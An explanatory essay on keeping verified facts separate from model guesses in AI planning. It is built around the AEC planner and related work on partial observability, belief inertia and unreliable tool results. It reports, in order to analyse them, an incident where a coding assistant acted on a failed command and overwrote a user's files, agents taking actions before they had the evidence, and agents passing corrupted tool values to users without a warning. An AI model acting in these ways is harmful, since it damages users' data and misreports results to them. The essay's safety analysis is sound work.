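# Separating Grounded Facts from Model Predictions in Planning

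## Plans, preconditions and facts the planner cannot see

An automated planner searches, before acting, for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It relies on a description of the world and a description of what each action does, but the description of the world may be incomplete. A household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, does not know what is behind the cabinet doors. It can go and look, or it can rely on a prediction from a learned model. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) lets predictions narrow the list of plans under consideration, but only facts with evidence from outside the model can be used to establish that a plan will work.

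### What a planner works with

Planners leave out most of the physical detail of a scene and describe it with predicates, which are statements that are true or false, such as "the microwave is open". The state is the set of predicates that are true at a given moment. Many physically different scenes can have the same state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey's (2026) doctoral thesis on robot planning, gives the example of a book that can lie anywhere on a table while "the book is on the table" stays true.

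In the format that most planners still use, which comes from a 1971 system called STRIPS, an action has preconditions, the predicates that must have a given value before it can run, and effects, the predicates it makes true or false. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the action of picking up an object this way. The robot's hand must be empty, and the robot and the object must be in the same place. Afterwards the robot is holding the object, its hand is no longer empty and the object is no longer where it was. In symbols, an action *a* can run in state *s* if Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state after it is (*s* − Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), where Add(*a*) is the set of predicates the action makes true, Del(*a*) is the set it makes false, and all other predicates stay the same.

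A plan is a sequence of such actions. It is feasible if each action can run in the state produced by the actions before it, and the final state satisfies the goal. (*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the more traditional word "valid".) Both conditions are needed because a plan can appear to reach the goal and still contain an action that cannot run.

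Suppose the goal is to put an apple in the microwave, and the planner has three candidate plans.

| Candidate plan | Steps | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Go to the fridge, open it, take the apple, go to the microwave, put the apple in | The apple is in the fridge; the microwave is open |
| B | Go to the counter, take the apple, go to the microwave, put the apple in | The apple is on the counter; the microwave is open |
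| C | Go to the cabinet, open it, take the apple, go to the microwave, put the apple in | The apple is in the cabinet; the microwave is open |

The right-hand column lists only the preconditions of each plan as a whole, which are the facts that must hold but that the plan doesn't bring about itself. For instance, putting the apple in the microwave requires holding the apple, but the column omits this because each plan already achieves it. None of the three plans has a step for opening the microwave. A sensible planner would soon add one, but the example leaves it out so that a single predicate affects all three plans.

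Tasks of this kind come from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores in which an agent often has to open drawers and cabinets to find what it needs. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it as both a text game and a matching 3D environment. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

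### Unseen is not the same as false

In the example, the planner has seen neither the apple nor the microwave door. This is called partial observability, which means the planner sees only part of the state of the world. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) created a simple case of it using Coin Collector, a text game about finding a coin in a set of rooms. They told language models which room the agent was in and which room held the coin, but not how any of the rooms were connected. The agent could find out whether a connection existed only by trying to move, which produced either a description of the new room or an error message.

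Classical planning software usually treats a missing predicate as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption and gave a good reason for it. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, the right conclusion is that flight 103 does not go there. Nobody would want to store the enormous list of flights that do not exist. But the convention presumes, in Reiter's words, "total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge of its own timetable, while a robot that has just entered a kitchen lacks it. Quartey warns against confusing the two cases, because failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book.

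Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats any fact it has no record of as false. It has no record of an apple in the fridge, on the counter or in the cabinet, so it treats all three as false, along with "the microwave is open". Every candidate plan then fails its preconditions, and the planner reports that the goal is out of reach, even though the apple may be in the fridge and the microwave may be open. The assumption can also let a plan pass without evidence when the plan needs a predicate to be false. For example, a fourth plan that required the microwave to be empty would pass because the planner had never looked inside.

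Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can make a consistent database contradict itself. Suppose a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)". Neither half can be proved from it, so the assumption adds "not P(a)" and "not P(b)", which together contradict the original statement. If a planner had correctly recorded only that the apple is in one of three places, the assumption would likewise add that the apple is in none of them.

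AEC adopts the alternative, which Reiter called the open-world assumption. A predicate that the planner has not observed stays unknown until there is evidence about it. In the example, the planner must consider six possible kitchens, because the apple could be in any of three places and the microwave door could be open or closed. Each plan on the list works in exactly one of the six, and no two work in the same one. None works in the three kitchens where the microwave is closed, so the planner needs a new plan there.

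Leaving unknown facts open is more accurate but takes more work, because the possibilities multiply. Twenty containers that may each be open or closed allow more than a million combinations. Tracking them all for long is impractical, so a planner needs some way to fill in the missing facts that matter.

### Looking and guessing

One way is a query, an interaction with the environment or a person that settles the value of a predicate. For example, the agent could ask the kitchen's owner where the apples are. More often a query is a short run of actions. When an ALFWorld agent walks up to a closed microwave, it learns from the returned text that the microwave is closed, so that query takes one step. Finding out what is in a closed fridge takes two, because the agent must also open it. Checking the counter, fridge, cabinet and microwave would take at most six steps, and Qu sets a limit of 50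 per task. That is practical here, but much less so in a kitchen with a dozen drawers.

Queries have side effects too. Opening the fridge to look for the apple leaves the fridge open, but it also reveals whatever else is inside, which the planner can record without another query. Qu therefore treats a query as a real action and records everything it reveals. Queries are comparatively reliable but not infallible, and AEC's guarantee about committed plans explicitly allows for queries that return the wrong answer.

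The planner can instead predict the missing fact. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses "world model" to mean a learned predictor of the next state given the present state and an action, while noting that the term's meaning varies by field. AEC uses a looser version. Its model takes the facts observed so far and one predicate, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the predicate holds, along with a separate number for how uncertain that score is. A model trained on enough text about kitchens might well score the fridge higher than the cabinet as a place for apples. The prediction takes some computation but no steps, and it can be wrong.

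How much an agent saves by guessing missing facts depends on the information behind its guesses. Huang and colleagues compared conservative agents, which relied only on facts that the task stated or that they had observed, with aggressive agents, which assumed a value for every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when an action failed. Both solved roughly the same share of problems. In Coin Collector, without any information about likely floor plans, the aggressive agents had many more failed attempts and saved few calls to the language model. When the experimenters supplied statistics about which rooms tended to be adjacent, the aggressive agents needed around 40 percent fewer calls than the conservative ones. Those statistics were accurate by construction, so the 40 percent reduction shows the benefit of good predictions and is little evidence of how a robot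 would perform if its model had learned the habits of a different household.

In Coin Collector, an agent whose action fails gets an error message and can try again. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' online tests, however, an action with an unmet precondition ended the episode. The agents could check the current state at any point without changing it, but they acted far more often than they checked, and unmet preconditions ended most of the failed episodes. The best configuration solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan from a full description, but no configuration exceeded 40 percent when it had to act step by step.

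An error message at least shows that something went wrong. Xiao and colleagues worry more about silent failures, in which a wrong prediction triggers no error and the plan runs to its end. In their running example, a robot must serve a heated chicken burger. If it has wrongly predicted which burger is chicken, it can fetch, heat and serve the wrong one without any action failing.

### The rule

Shuhui Qu, at Stanford University, published AEC in February 2026. Earlier planners had already guessed while searching and checked before acting, but Qu states the separation between guessing and checking as a formal rule. The planner keeps a "grounded fact store used for commitment" (accepting a plan for execution) and a separate "belief store used only for pruning candidate plans" (dropping them from consideration). The planner can therefore use a belief to reject a plan, but never to justify executing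 one.

Qu represents the planner's situation as a triple (*w*, *ŵ*, *H*). The grounded store *w* holds grounded facts, which are predicates whose values can come only from the initial observation, a query or feedback from an action. The belief store *ŵ* holds predictions, each with a value and an uncertainty. *H* is the finite set of candidate plans. A precondition in neither store is unresolved. The planner queries some unresolved preconditions and predicts others.

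At the start of the apple task, *w* might contain little more than the fact that the robot's hand is empty. *ŵ* is empty, and *H* contains plans A, B and C. The world model then predicts, with low uncertainty, that the apple is in the fridge. This prediction goes into *ŵ*, and the planner prunes B and C, which need the apple to be somewhere else. Only plan A is left, but it is not ready for execution because *w* contains nothing about the apple or the microwave door. The robot could add both facts to *w* by looking into the fridge and at the microwave, whereas a more confident prediction would still go only into *ŵ*.

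For their conservative agents, Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even choosing which room to explore because of a hunch about where it leads. AEC is more permissive and lets such a hunch guide the search. But it is stricter than the household planner of Xiao and colleagues, which is similar in many ways. In that system, a language model proposes hypotheses such as "there may be a plate in fridge2", and the planner marks each one Unknown until the robot has tested it, in this case by standing at the open fridge. If a hypothesis comes without a condition for testing it, however, the planner treats it as true. Under Qu's rule, the hypothesis would remain a belief, and a plan that depended on it could not pass.

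The rule depends on the difference between a plan that looks likely to work and a plan that is certified. Suppose the world model gives an 80 percent probability that the apple is in the fridge, 15 percent that it is on the counter and 5 percent that it is in the cabinet, and a 90 percent probability that the microwave is open. If the apple's location and the microwave door are independent, plan A has a 72 percent chance of working, plan B 13.5 percent and plan C 4.5 percent. Plan A is the best bet, but it would fail more than one time in four. Even with a 99 percent chance of working, it would be uncertified, because certification in AEC is the yes-or-no result of a verifier that reads *w* and ignores *ŵ*, however confident the entries in *ŵ* are.

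A plan can be certified even if the model did not rate it highly. If the robot had passed the counter before making any predictions, and had seen an apple there and the microwave open, plan B would have had the evidence it needed, even at 13.5 percent. The support that certification provides is only as good as the observations and action descriptions behind it. If the camera mistook a tomato for an apple, plan B could pass the check and still lead the robot to put the wrong thing in the microwave.

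## How a prediction turns into a fact

Qu's rule assumes that a planner can distinguish grounded facts from its other records. In practice, predictions get mixed in with the facts, usually without anyone deciding that they should. When the planner needs a value to continue, the model supplies a prediction, and the program then treats it as something the robot observed.

### Guesses in the planner's state

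The simplest example is a planner that keeps a single list of facts. Standard planning software needs a definite value for "the microwave is open", but the world model has given that predicate a score of 0.9. So the program rounds 0.9 up to true and adds the predicate to the state. Later steps can't distinguish this entry from "the robot's hand is empty", which the robot observed. Language models may make the same mistake without any rounding, since they tend to treat statistics in a prompt almost as facts. Qu sees this danger in WKM, an earlier agent that predicts missing predicates without checking each one against the environment.

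A single prediction with a 90 percent chance of being right may be an acceptable risk, but a plan needs all of its preconditions to hold. If a plan has three preconditions, the model is right about each 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. With seven preconditions, the chance falls to about 48 percent, but the planner's state still lists all seven as facts, with no record of their uncertainty.

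Real errors are rarely independent. The chance that all three predictions are right would be 70 percent if the errors never occurred together, and 90 percent if they always did. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. But errors that occur together are harder to notice because they are consistent with each other. For example, a model that mistakes a holiday flat for a family home will be wrong about the fridge, the fruit bowl and the pantry at once.

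### Guesses built on other guesses

A planner can produce this kind of agreement by itself if it feeds the model's earlier guesses back to the model as input. Say there is a 70 percent chance that the household went shopping today. If it did, there is a 95 percent chance that the apple is in the fridge, and if it didn't, the chance is 40 percent. The robot has seen neither the shopping nor the apple. The correct probability that the apple is in the fridge is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5 percent.

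Suppose the planner now records the shopping trip as a fact. The model then gives a 95 percent probability that the apple is in the fridge, and the planner records that as a fact too. If the planner queries the model about the shopping trip again, using the apple as evidence, Bayes' rule gives 0.665 / 0.785, or 85 percent, up from the original 70 percent. Both probabilities have risen even though nobody has checked the fridge.

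Qu forbids this with a rule called "no belief leakage". The world model receives only the grounded store *w*, never the belief store *ŵ*, so one guess can't become evidence for another. The drawback is that some guesses are relevant to others. This matters little if the model predicts well, because a direct query about the apple should then account for both possibilities about the shopping and return 78.5 percent. A given language model may not do this accurately.

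The restriction is easy to enforce when a program assembles each question from *w*. It is much harder to enforce in an agent that keeps its thoughts, actions and observations in one running text, because the model generates each new thought from all the preceding text, including its own speculation.

### Notes that lose the doubt

Running texts also get long, and an agent has to shorten them. Early in the task, its notes might contain "the apple is probably in the fridge, not checked yet". Thirty steps later, a language model condenses the notes, and the line becomes "apple: fridge". The next planning call starts from the condensed version, where the guess now reads as a fact, even though the model has made no new prediction. A memory that stores probabilities would have prevented this.

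A database can lose the reason a statement was removed, as well as the statement's probability. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, complained that most AI databases used the same operation to remove a statement that turned out to have been false all along and one that had been true but no longer was. The consequences are often the same. If "there is gas in the car" is removed, "the car is drivable" has to be removed too, whether the tank was empty from the start or the driver has used up the gas.

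If a robot's planner mixes guesses with observations but stores only current values, it can't tell whether a wrong value was a bad guess or an observation that is now out of date. This matters when, for example, the planner's record places an apple in the fridge and the robot finds none. If the apple was never there, the planner guessed wrong and anything it inferred from that guess is suspect, but if the robot saw the apple and somebody has since eaten it, the planner only needs to update the record.

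### Little Nell

McDermott's paper is better known for a rescue story in which Nell lies tied to a railway track as a train approaches. Dudley, the problem solver, knows that if Nell is going to be mashed, he must remove her from the tracks. He works out a plan to reach her in time, and the system adds to his world model the fact that he will carry it out.

Dudley's system also contains a program that keeps the database consistent and deletes plans that no longer have a purpose. The program finds that "Nell is going to be mashed" is now false, since Dudley is going to save her. That statement was the only justification for the plan, so the program deletes the plan. Without the plan, Nell is in danger again, the statement becomes true again, and the cycle restarts. McDermott thought that, depending on the implementation, the program might loop forever or conclude that Nell is safe without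 Dudley doing anything.

Unlike the guess about the microwave, Dudley's prediction may be accurate, since he probably can save her. But he has forgotten that it depends on his own action. The apple task could go wrong in the same way. If a planner adopts plan A and records "the apple is in the microwave", its database shows the goal as already reached, so the planner has no reason to send the robot to the fridge.

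McDermott's diagnosis was that the logic could not express "Nell is going to be mashed *unless* I save her". He considered "unless" hard to formalize and did not pursue it further. Forbidding agents from believing that their plans will succeed would be simpler, but Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, explains why it is too crude. Someone who intends to spend August in London needs to believe that they will be there, or they couldn't sensibly plan to see a play at the Globe that month. Nor can an agent just keep every intention it forms. In Thomason's example, Alex plans to buy beer for the weekend and then hears that a visiting friend will bring some. Alex should drop the plan, while Dudley should keep his plan to save Nell, even though both believe that their goal will come about.

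Two earlier proposals have trouble with this pair of cases. Andrew Haas suggested in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* be mashed, which remains true after he has made his plan. But Alex's friend might forget the beer, and Alex can still reasonably stay home. Thomason adds that mere possibilities would give agents far too many reasons to act, since a stock that might rise and might fall would be a reason both to buy and to sell. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed agents that keep a goal until they believe it is achieved or impossible. Such an agent would rescue Nell, but it also seems likely to go on shopping for beer it doesn't need.

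Thomason argues that McDermott's "unless" is workable after all. An agent should abandon an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it acted on none of its plans for achieving it. The condition has to cover every plan because Dudley may have two equally good routes to the tracks. If he didn't take the first, he would take the second, so Nell would be saved without the first plan, but that is no reason to give up the first plan.

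An agent can approximate this test in simple ways. Dudley can check what would happen to Nell if he carried out the plan he had before he heard about her, which was to make breakfast and read a novel. Alternatively, the agent can store the reasons for each belief about the future and check whether "Nell will be safe" depends on anything it intends to do. The test doesn't settle the case where Dudley and a colleague each promise to rescue Nell if the other doesn't. If each relies on the other's promise, both stay at home. Thomason doesn't count this against the proposal, because common sense doesn't settle it either.

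### Strong and weak beliefs

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, build the dependence into the database itself. Strong beliefs concern the world and the actions that are possible in it, whatever the agent intends to do. Weak beliefs are those that follow once the agent also assumes that it will carry out its intentions. If *SB* is the set of strong beliefs and *I* is the set of intentions, each a pair of an action *a* and a time *t*, the weak beliefs are

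WB(*SB*, *I*) = Cn(*SB* ∪ {do(*a*)ₜ : (*a*, *t*) ∈ *I*}),

where Cn means "everything that follows from". The beliefs that the planner uses are the strong ones. That the train will hit Nell if nobody moves her is a strong belief, and Dudley's plan does not remove it. That she will be safe is a weak belief, and it lasts only as long as the plan does.

Weak beliefs are still useful for planning. Bobby, the household robot in the paper's examples, intends to buy food and can therefore plan to cook it afterwards. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it drops the intention to buy food, and with it the belief that there will be food. It may then drop the cooking plan too. Adopting an intention, however, never changes a strong belief, which van Zee and colleagues describe as protection against wishful thinking.

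However, their system is more lenient than Qu's about preconditions. An agent may intend an action without believing that its preconditions hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they fail. Under this rule, a robot could adopt plan A while knowing nothing about the microwave door. The paper acknowledges some odd consequences. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, can't afford both, and could get the money only by robbing a bank in between. The two intentions may then count as coherent, and the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

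The two distinctions also differ in a more basic way. Strong and weak beliefs are separated by whether they depend on the agent's own plans, whereas Qu separates beliefs by whether they have outside support. "The apple is in the fridge" does not depend on any plan, so it could count as a strong belief even if a model had generated it without evidence. Separating strong from weak beliefs therefore solves Dudley's problem but does not stop someone from treating a guess as true.

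AEC should avoid both problems as long as planned effects stay out of *w* until the robot has evidence for them. To check that a plan reaches the goal, the verifier has to calculate the state the plan would produce. If the program saved that state in *w*, it would have the same problem as Dudley.

### Effects that never happened

Dudley records an effect before he acts. A more common mistake is to act and then record the effect without checking that it occurred. The robot sends the command to open the fridge, then records that the fridge is open because that is the effect listed in the action's description. The record is usually correct, but sometimes the door sticks and the fridge stays closed.

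In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta apparently lost a set of files to this kind of mistake while using Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page gives Gupta's report that the assistant misinterpreted a failed command to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and started moving files into it. According to Slashdot, a technology news site that relayed Mashable's coverage, each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous one, so only the last file survived.

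The assistant later told Gupta that the command had "likely failed silently". This is the model's reconstruction of its own mistake, so it is weaker evidence than the missing files. Gupta is also the only source for the account, and Google had not commented when Mashable published. If the account is accurate, one command to list the folders would have prevented the loss. Under Qu's rule, "the folder exists" was a belief until a check like that confirmed it, and a gate that blocks unsupported actions would have stopped the first move.

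However, looking is not always enough. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Wang, Leong and colleagues examined agents that receive an observation and then reason as if they hadn't. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to search for one. The researchers found this kind of error in most of the failed attempts they examined in ALFWorld, the household benchmark that the apple task comes from.

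To find out what was going on, Wang and colleagues stopped the agent at various moments and put a yes-or-no question to it, such as whether the key is in the box. They did not use the written answer. They compared the raw scores, ℓ, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the circumstances, so they subtracted the same difference for an empty history:

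β = [ℓ(yes | history) − ℓ(no | history)] − [ℓ(yes | no history) − ℓ(no | no history)].

Multiplying β by +1 if the true answer is yes, or −1 if it is no, gives a positive number when the agent leans towards the truth.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglected observations from agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and measured this number at three points. Before the action, it was close to zero, so the agent had no strong belief. After the action but before the result arrived, it was strongly negative, because the agent had confidently predicted the wrong result. After the observation, it rose slightly but stayed below zero. They call this "belief inertia".

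They then added a description of the true state to the agent's history. The number became positive and the agents succeeded more often, which supports the idea that the stale belief was causing the failures. But the description may have contained more than the observation the agent had ignored, and the extra information could also have helped. The agent had neglected something in all 100 cases, so the measurements show what happens inside an agent when it fails but can't show how often an ordinary observation corrects a wrong expectation.

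The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expected, compare that with what it observed, and only then revise a written summary of the situation. On ALFWorld tasks that the agents had not seen in training, the method raised the success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning from 70.8 to 79.1 percent. The success rate of a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting, rose only from 47.6 to 49.8 percent.

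In the published formula, the agent already has the new observation as an input when it writes its expectation, so the expectation isn't really made in advance. The summary is plain text, and the method doesn't require it to mark which sentences came from an observation. The summary corrects some stale beliefs, but a later guess could enter it as easily as an observation could.

### Acting before the evidence is in

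SAFEACTBENCH, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how often current agents act without the facts that would justify the action. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 656 cases for it in areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart-home control. In a typical case, an agent gets a request to refund a duplicate charge. Before it issues the refund, it has to establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and what the amount is. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right charge by luck, which SAFEACTBENCH does not count as a success, though most benchmarks would.

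The scoring uses Lin and colleagues' Evidence Ledger, which records each fact the agent has established, where it came from and which object it describes. An action *a* is supported only if the agent established every fact in *R*(*a*), the set of facts that *a* requires, before it acted. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 establishes nothing about charge C2, even if C2 was for the same amount. The results of earlier actions also count as evidence. If the agent has to quote a refund number to the customer, it must use the number that the refund returned.

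A fixed program, not a language model, does the scoring. Reviewers checked 300 actions by real agents and disagreed with the program on five. The benchmark's writers chose the required facts themselves, but in a separate check of 120 cases, two annotators worked out the requirements without having seen the official list. They agreed with each other about 93 percent of the time on whether a fact was necessary.

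In 86 of the cases, the agent only judges a proposed action. Another 175 require an investigation but no action, 131 require exactly one action, and 264 require several actions that depend on each other. Lin and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), each in two harnesses, the programs that pass observations to the model and execute its tool calls. Each of the ten configurations attempted every case three times.

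The clearest evidence comes from the single-action cases, where agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0 to 66.9 percent of the episodes in which they tried to act, depending on the configuration. When agents waited for complete evidence, nine of the ten configurations succeeded in 93.2 to 100 percent of episodes, and the tenth in 83.3 percent. These success rates probably overstate the agents' ability a little, since the cases in which an agent finishes its investigation may be easier. Still, they suggest that the agents' main weakness is in deciding when they know enough, and much less in carrying out the action.

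The agents may not have guessed in all those episodes. The benchmark measures observable support, meaning the information an agent had obtained by the time it acted, so it can't show what the model relied on. An agent that refunds a charge without checking its eligibility may have assumed the charge was eligible, or it may never have considered the question. An agent can also fetch every required record and then act on a guess.

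The agents sometimes did too little instead of acting too early. In cases where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, they stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 percent of episodes. A configuration that acts too early less often may also just be acting less. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66 percent of single-action cases in one harness and 29 percent in the other. But in the second harness it took no action in 37 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent in the first, and its overall failure rate hardly changed.

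Poor judgement of the evidence explains little of this. On 100 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues gave three configurations the complete evidence and a valid proposed action, and they correctly approved it 95 to 99 percent of the time. The same configurations succeeded in only 28 to 52 percent of those cases when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves. In a further test, the agents had to find the evidence but received a proposed action, which was sometimes wrong. The gap between finding the evidence and being given it was much smaller, mostly between 5 and 22 points, and one configuration did better when it had to find the evidence. So a good part of the larger gap seems to come from having to construct the action.

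Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, across three configurations, so that the agents couldn't complete the evidence by searching. The agents acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. This doesn't prove that the agents noticed the gap before acting, but they are unlikely to have simply forgotten to look. Action fell more, by 54.5 to 70 points, when a record contradicted a requirement, which was possible in 22 cases.

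The next experiment kept the record unavailable and changed what else the agent was told. The table shows in how many of the 43 cases the agent acted.

| What the agent was told | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool responses, presented together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
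| The requester's word that the missing record was checked and satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The explicit warning had no clear effect on any of the three agents. Presenting the tool responses together may help, though only Qwen3.8's drop was statistically significant at the usual level. Surprisingly, all three became much more reluctant to go ahead when they had the requester's word (bottom row). Lin and colleagues read this as a response to a claim that conflicts with what the agent can find. If they are right, agents may be better at noticing that two statements conflict than that a statement they need is missing.

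## What counts as a grounded fact

An agent can look up every fact it needs and still act on a false one. A lookup returns a camera image, a line of text or a database row, which a program must convert into a predicate with a value before the fact can enter the grounded store *w*. The program can convert the evidence incorrectly, or the source can be wrong. A correct value may also be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

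### Getting into the store

In AEC, the first observation, queries and feedback from actions can all add facts to *w*. If *v* is the answer to a query about predicate *p*, and Δ*w* is the set of extra facts it reveals, the update is

*w* ← *w* ∪ {(*p*, *v*)} ∪ Δ*w*.

The observation grounder turns the first images and text into predicates. Qu requires it to mark a predicate true only if direct evidence supports it. When the evidence is weak, the grounder must abstain, leaving the predicate unknown. Suppose the robot sees something round and red half hidden behind the toaster, and its vision model gives a 70 percent chance that it is an apple. The grounder should record nothing, so plan B still lacks the fact it needs, and the robot must use one of its 50 steps to walk to the counter.

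A stricter grounder therefore requires more queries, which can make a robot run out of steps on a task it could have finished. A laxer grounder saves steps but records a 70 percent guess as a fact, and the verifier can't tell the difference. AEC's guarantee doesn't cover this mistake because it accounts for errors in later queries but assumes the first observation is correct.

Qu states the requirement for predicates that the grounder marks as true, but those it marks as false need the same care. If the toaster hides half the counter, not seeing an apple is weak evidence that there is none on the counter. Plans can depend on such negative facts, for example when the microwave must be empty.

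### Reading is also predicting

The 70 percent in this example came from a neural network, and a 99 percent would too. A vision model takes in pixels and returns the label its training makes most likely. It is also a fallible predictor, so one could object that *w* is just a second, more accurate belief store.

The vision model and the world model differ in what their outputs depend on. If somebody closes the microwave, the camera image changes, and the vision model's output should change with it. The world model's 90 percent for "the microwave is open" stays the same, because it wasn't based on any information about this particular door. The vision model's error rate is also fairly easy to measure, by photographing a few hundred microwaves and counting its mistakes. Someone could test the world model in a few hundred kitchens too, but the result would be a poor guide to the one household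 that always keeps the door shut. This second difference is partly a matter of degree, since a vision model's error rate also changes with the lighting.

The chance that a particular entry is wrong depends on how common the recorded state is, as well as on the model's measured error rate. Suppose the vision model classifies both open and closed doors correctly 95 percent of the time, and 90 percent of microwaves in such kitchens are open. An "open" reading is then correct 99.4 percent of the time. A "closed" reading is correct only 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68 percent, of the time, because open doors are so common that the few misread as closed make up almost a third of those readings. A surprising reading is worth checking again, preferably from another angle, since the same glare will probably cause the same mistake.

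The model's expectations about kitchens should not correct the reading automatically, because the entry in *w* would then be partly a guess about kitchens in general. Large vision models may mix such expectations into their readings unprompted. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, which describes their system for automating repetitive desktop tasks. They withhold the task, the code and the purpose of the step from the component that describes what changed between two screenshots. They reason that an observer given the agent's intention to save a file can no longer distinguish a saved file from the agent's belief that it saved one.

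The same system includes a calibrated classifier that checks preconditions from the screen. Before each action that changes something, such as a click or a file write, a vision-language model receives the current screen, the task, the proposed action, an explanation of the step and a list of the steps already taken. It then has to answer yes or no to whether the action should run now. The program compares the probabilities of the two answers,

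p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

and blocks the action if p_no reaches a threshold θ. To choose θ, Suh and colleagues propose first running the classifier on a set of trial runs without letting it block anything. They then take the lowest threshold that keeps wrong blocks in successful runs within a chosen limit. "Calibrated" refers to this choice of threshold, so a p_no of 0.8 need not mean that the action is wrong 80 percent of the time.

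With θ at 0.78, the researchers tested two models as the classifier. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interrupted at most 8.4 percent of correct runs, but when the researchers started programs from unexpected screens, it let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have stopped. Qwen3.8-27B let through only 6 of the 24, but it interrupted 9.4 to 25 percent of correct runs. Twenty-four cases are few, but they show how much the choice of model matters even when the evidence is on the screen.

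Suh and colleagues consider a needless interruption worse than a missed error when other safeguards are in place. They let the action run if the model answers neither yes nor no. A grounder for *w* would need the opposite default, because an unclear reading should leave the predicate unknown. It would also work better without the explanation of the step, for the same reason they give for keeping their observer uninformed.

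### Tool results that look normal

Software agents mostly learn about the world from the tools they call, and a bad result can look like a good one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, describes how a logging bug put an error page into a cache. A language model mistook the error text for news, wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and sent it to the user as a routine digest, and no test failed. Because the error text came from outside the model, a rule that checked only origin would have accepted the supposed crisis as a fact in *w*.

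A more careful entry would record the grounded fact that the cache returned a certain text at a certain time. Inferring a crisis at Hugging Face from that text requires a further reason to trust the cache.

Simple rules can catch some bad results. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived such rules from normal tool calls, for example that a certain number is always positive or that a field in the result always matches the one in the request. On difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, their detector flagged 79.6 percent of planted faults and 1.39 percent of sound results. It flagged only 46 percent of the faults that they modelled on real incidents and that fell outside the rules.

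Warning the agent about suspicious results raised the share of ToolMaze tasks it completed from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. The warnings also listed other tools to try, and without that list the measured gain disappeared. So telling an agent that a fact is doubtful may help little unless the agent has another way to check it.

Plausible errors are harder to catch. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool returns a believable amount but attaches it to the wrong store, while the source table still has the right pairing. Retrying is a strong remedy if the fault occurs once. If the tool keeps returning bad evidence, agents still adopt wrong answers after checking, which suggests that a second check should get its evidence in a different way from the first. Noticing the problem may not be enough either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that some agents questioned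 a corrupted result, and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted one without a warning.

A wrong tool result can also lead an agent to abandon a correct observation. In *ToolGate* (2026), an agent that had read an image correctly and then received a wrong tool output switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 percent). This figure is rough because another AI model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that labelling disagreed on 35 percent of the cases. Still, the finding counts against letting every new result overwrite an older observation.

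If an attacker manipulates a source, the agent may read it correctly and still record a falsehood. An error rate measured on honest sources doesn't apply, because the attacker chooses what the agent sees. The agent needs a reason to trust the source, or a second source that the attacker doesn't control.

### When true facts stop being true

AEC's update only adds entries to *w*, but queries and actions change the world. Suppose the robot arrives at the fridge and records "the fridge is open" as false, then opens the fridge to look for the apple and records the same predicate as true. Under the published formula, *w* now contains both entries. A program that keeps one value per predicate would overwrite the first. Qu's appendix does call for new evidence to override old facts, but it refers back to the same formula for doing so.

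Overwriting works only for predicates that the robot observes again. If the robot takes the apple from the fridge, Del(*a*) in the action's description removes "the apple is in the fridge", even if nobody looks into the fridge afterwards. But no action description covers a family member closing the microwave while the robot is in another room. AEC replans when an action fails or when an observation contradicts something the rest of the plan needs, so it would discover this change only when the robot got back.

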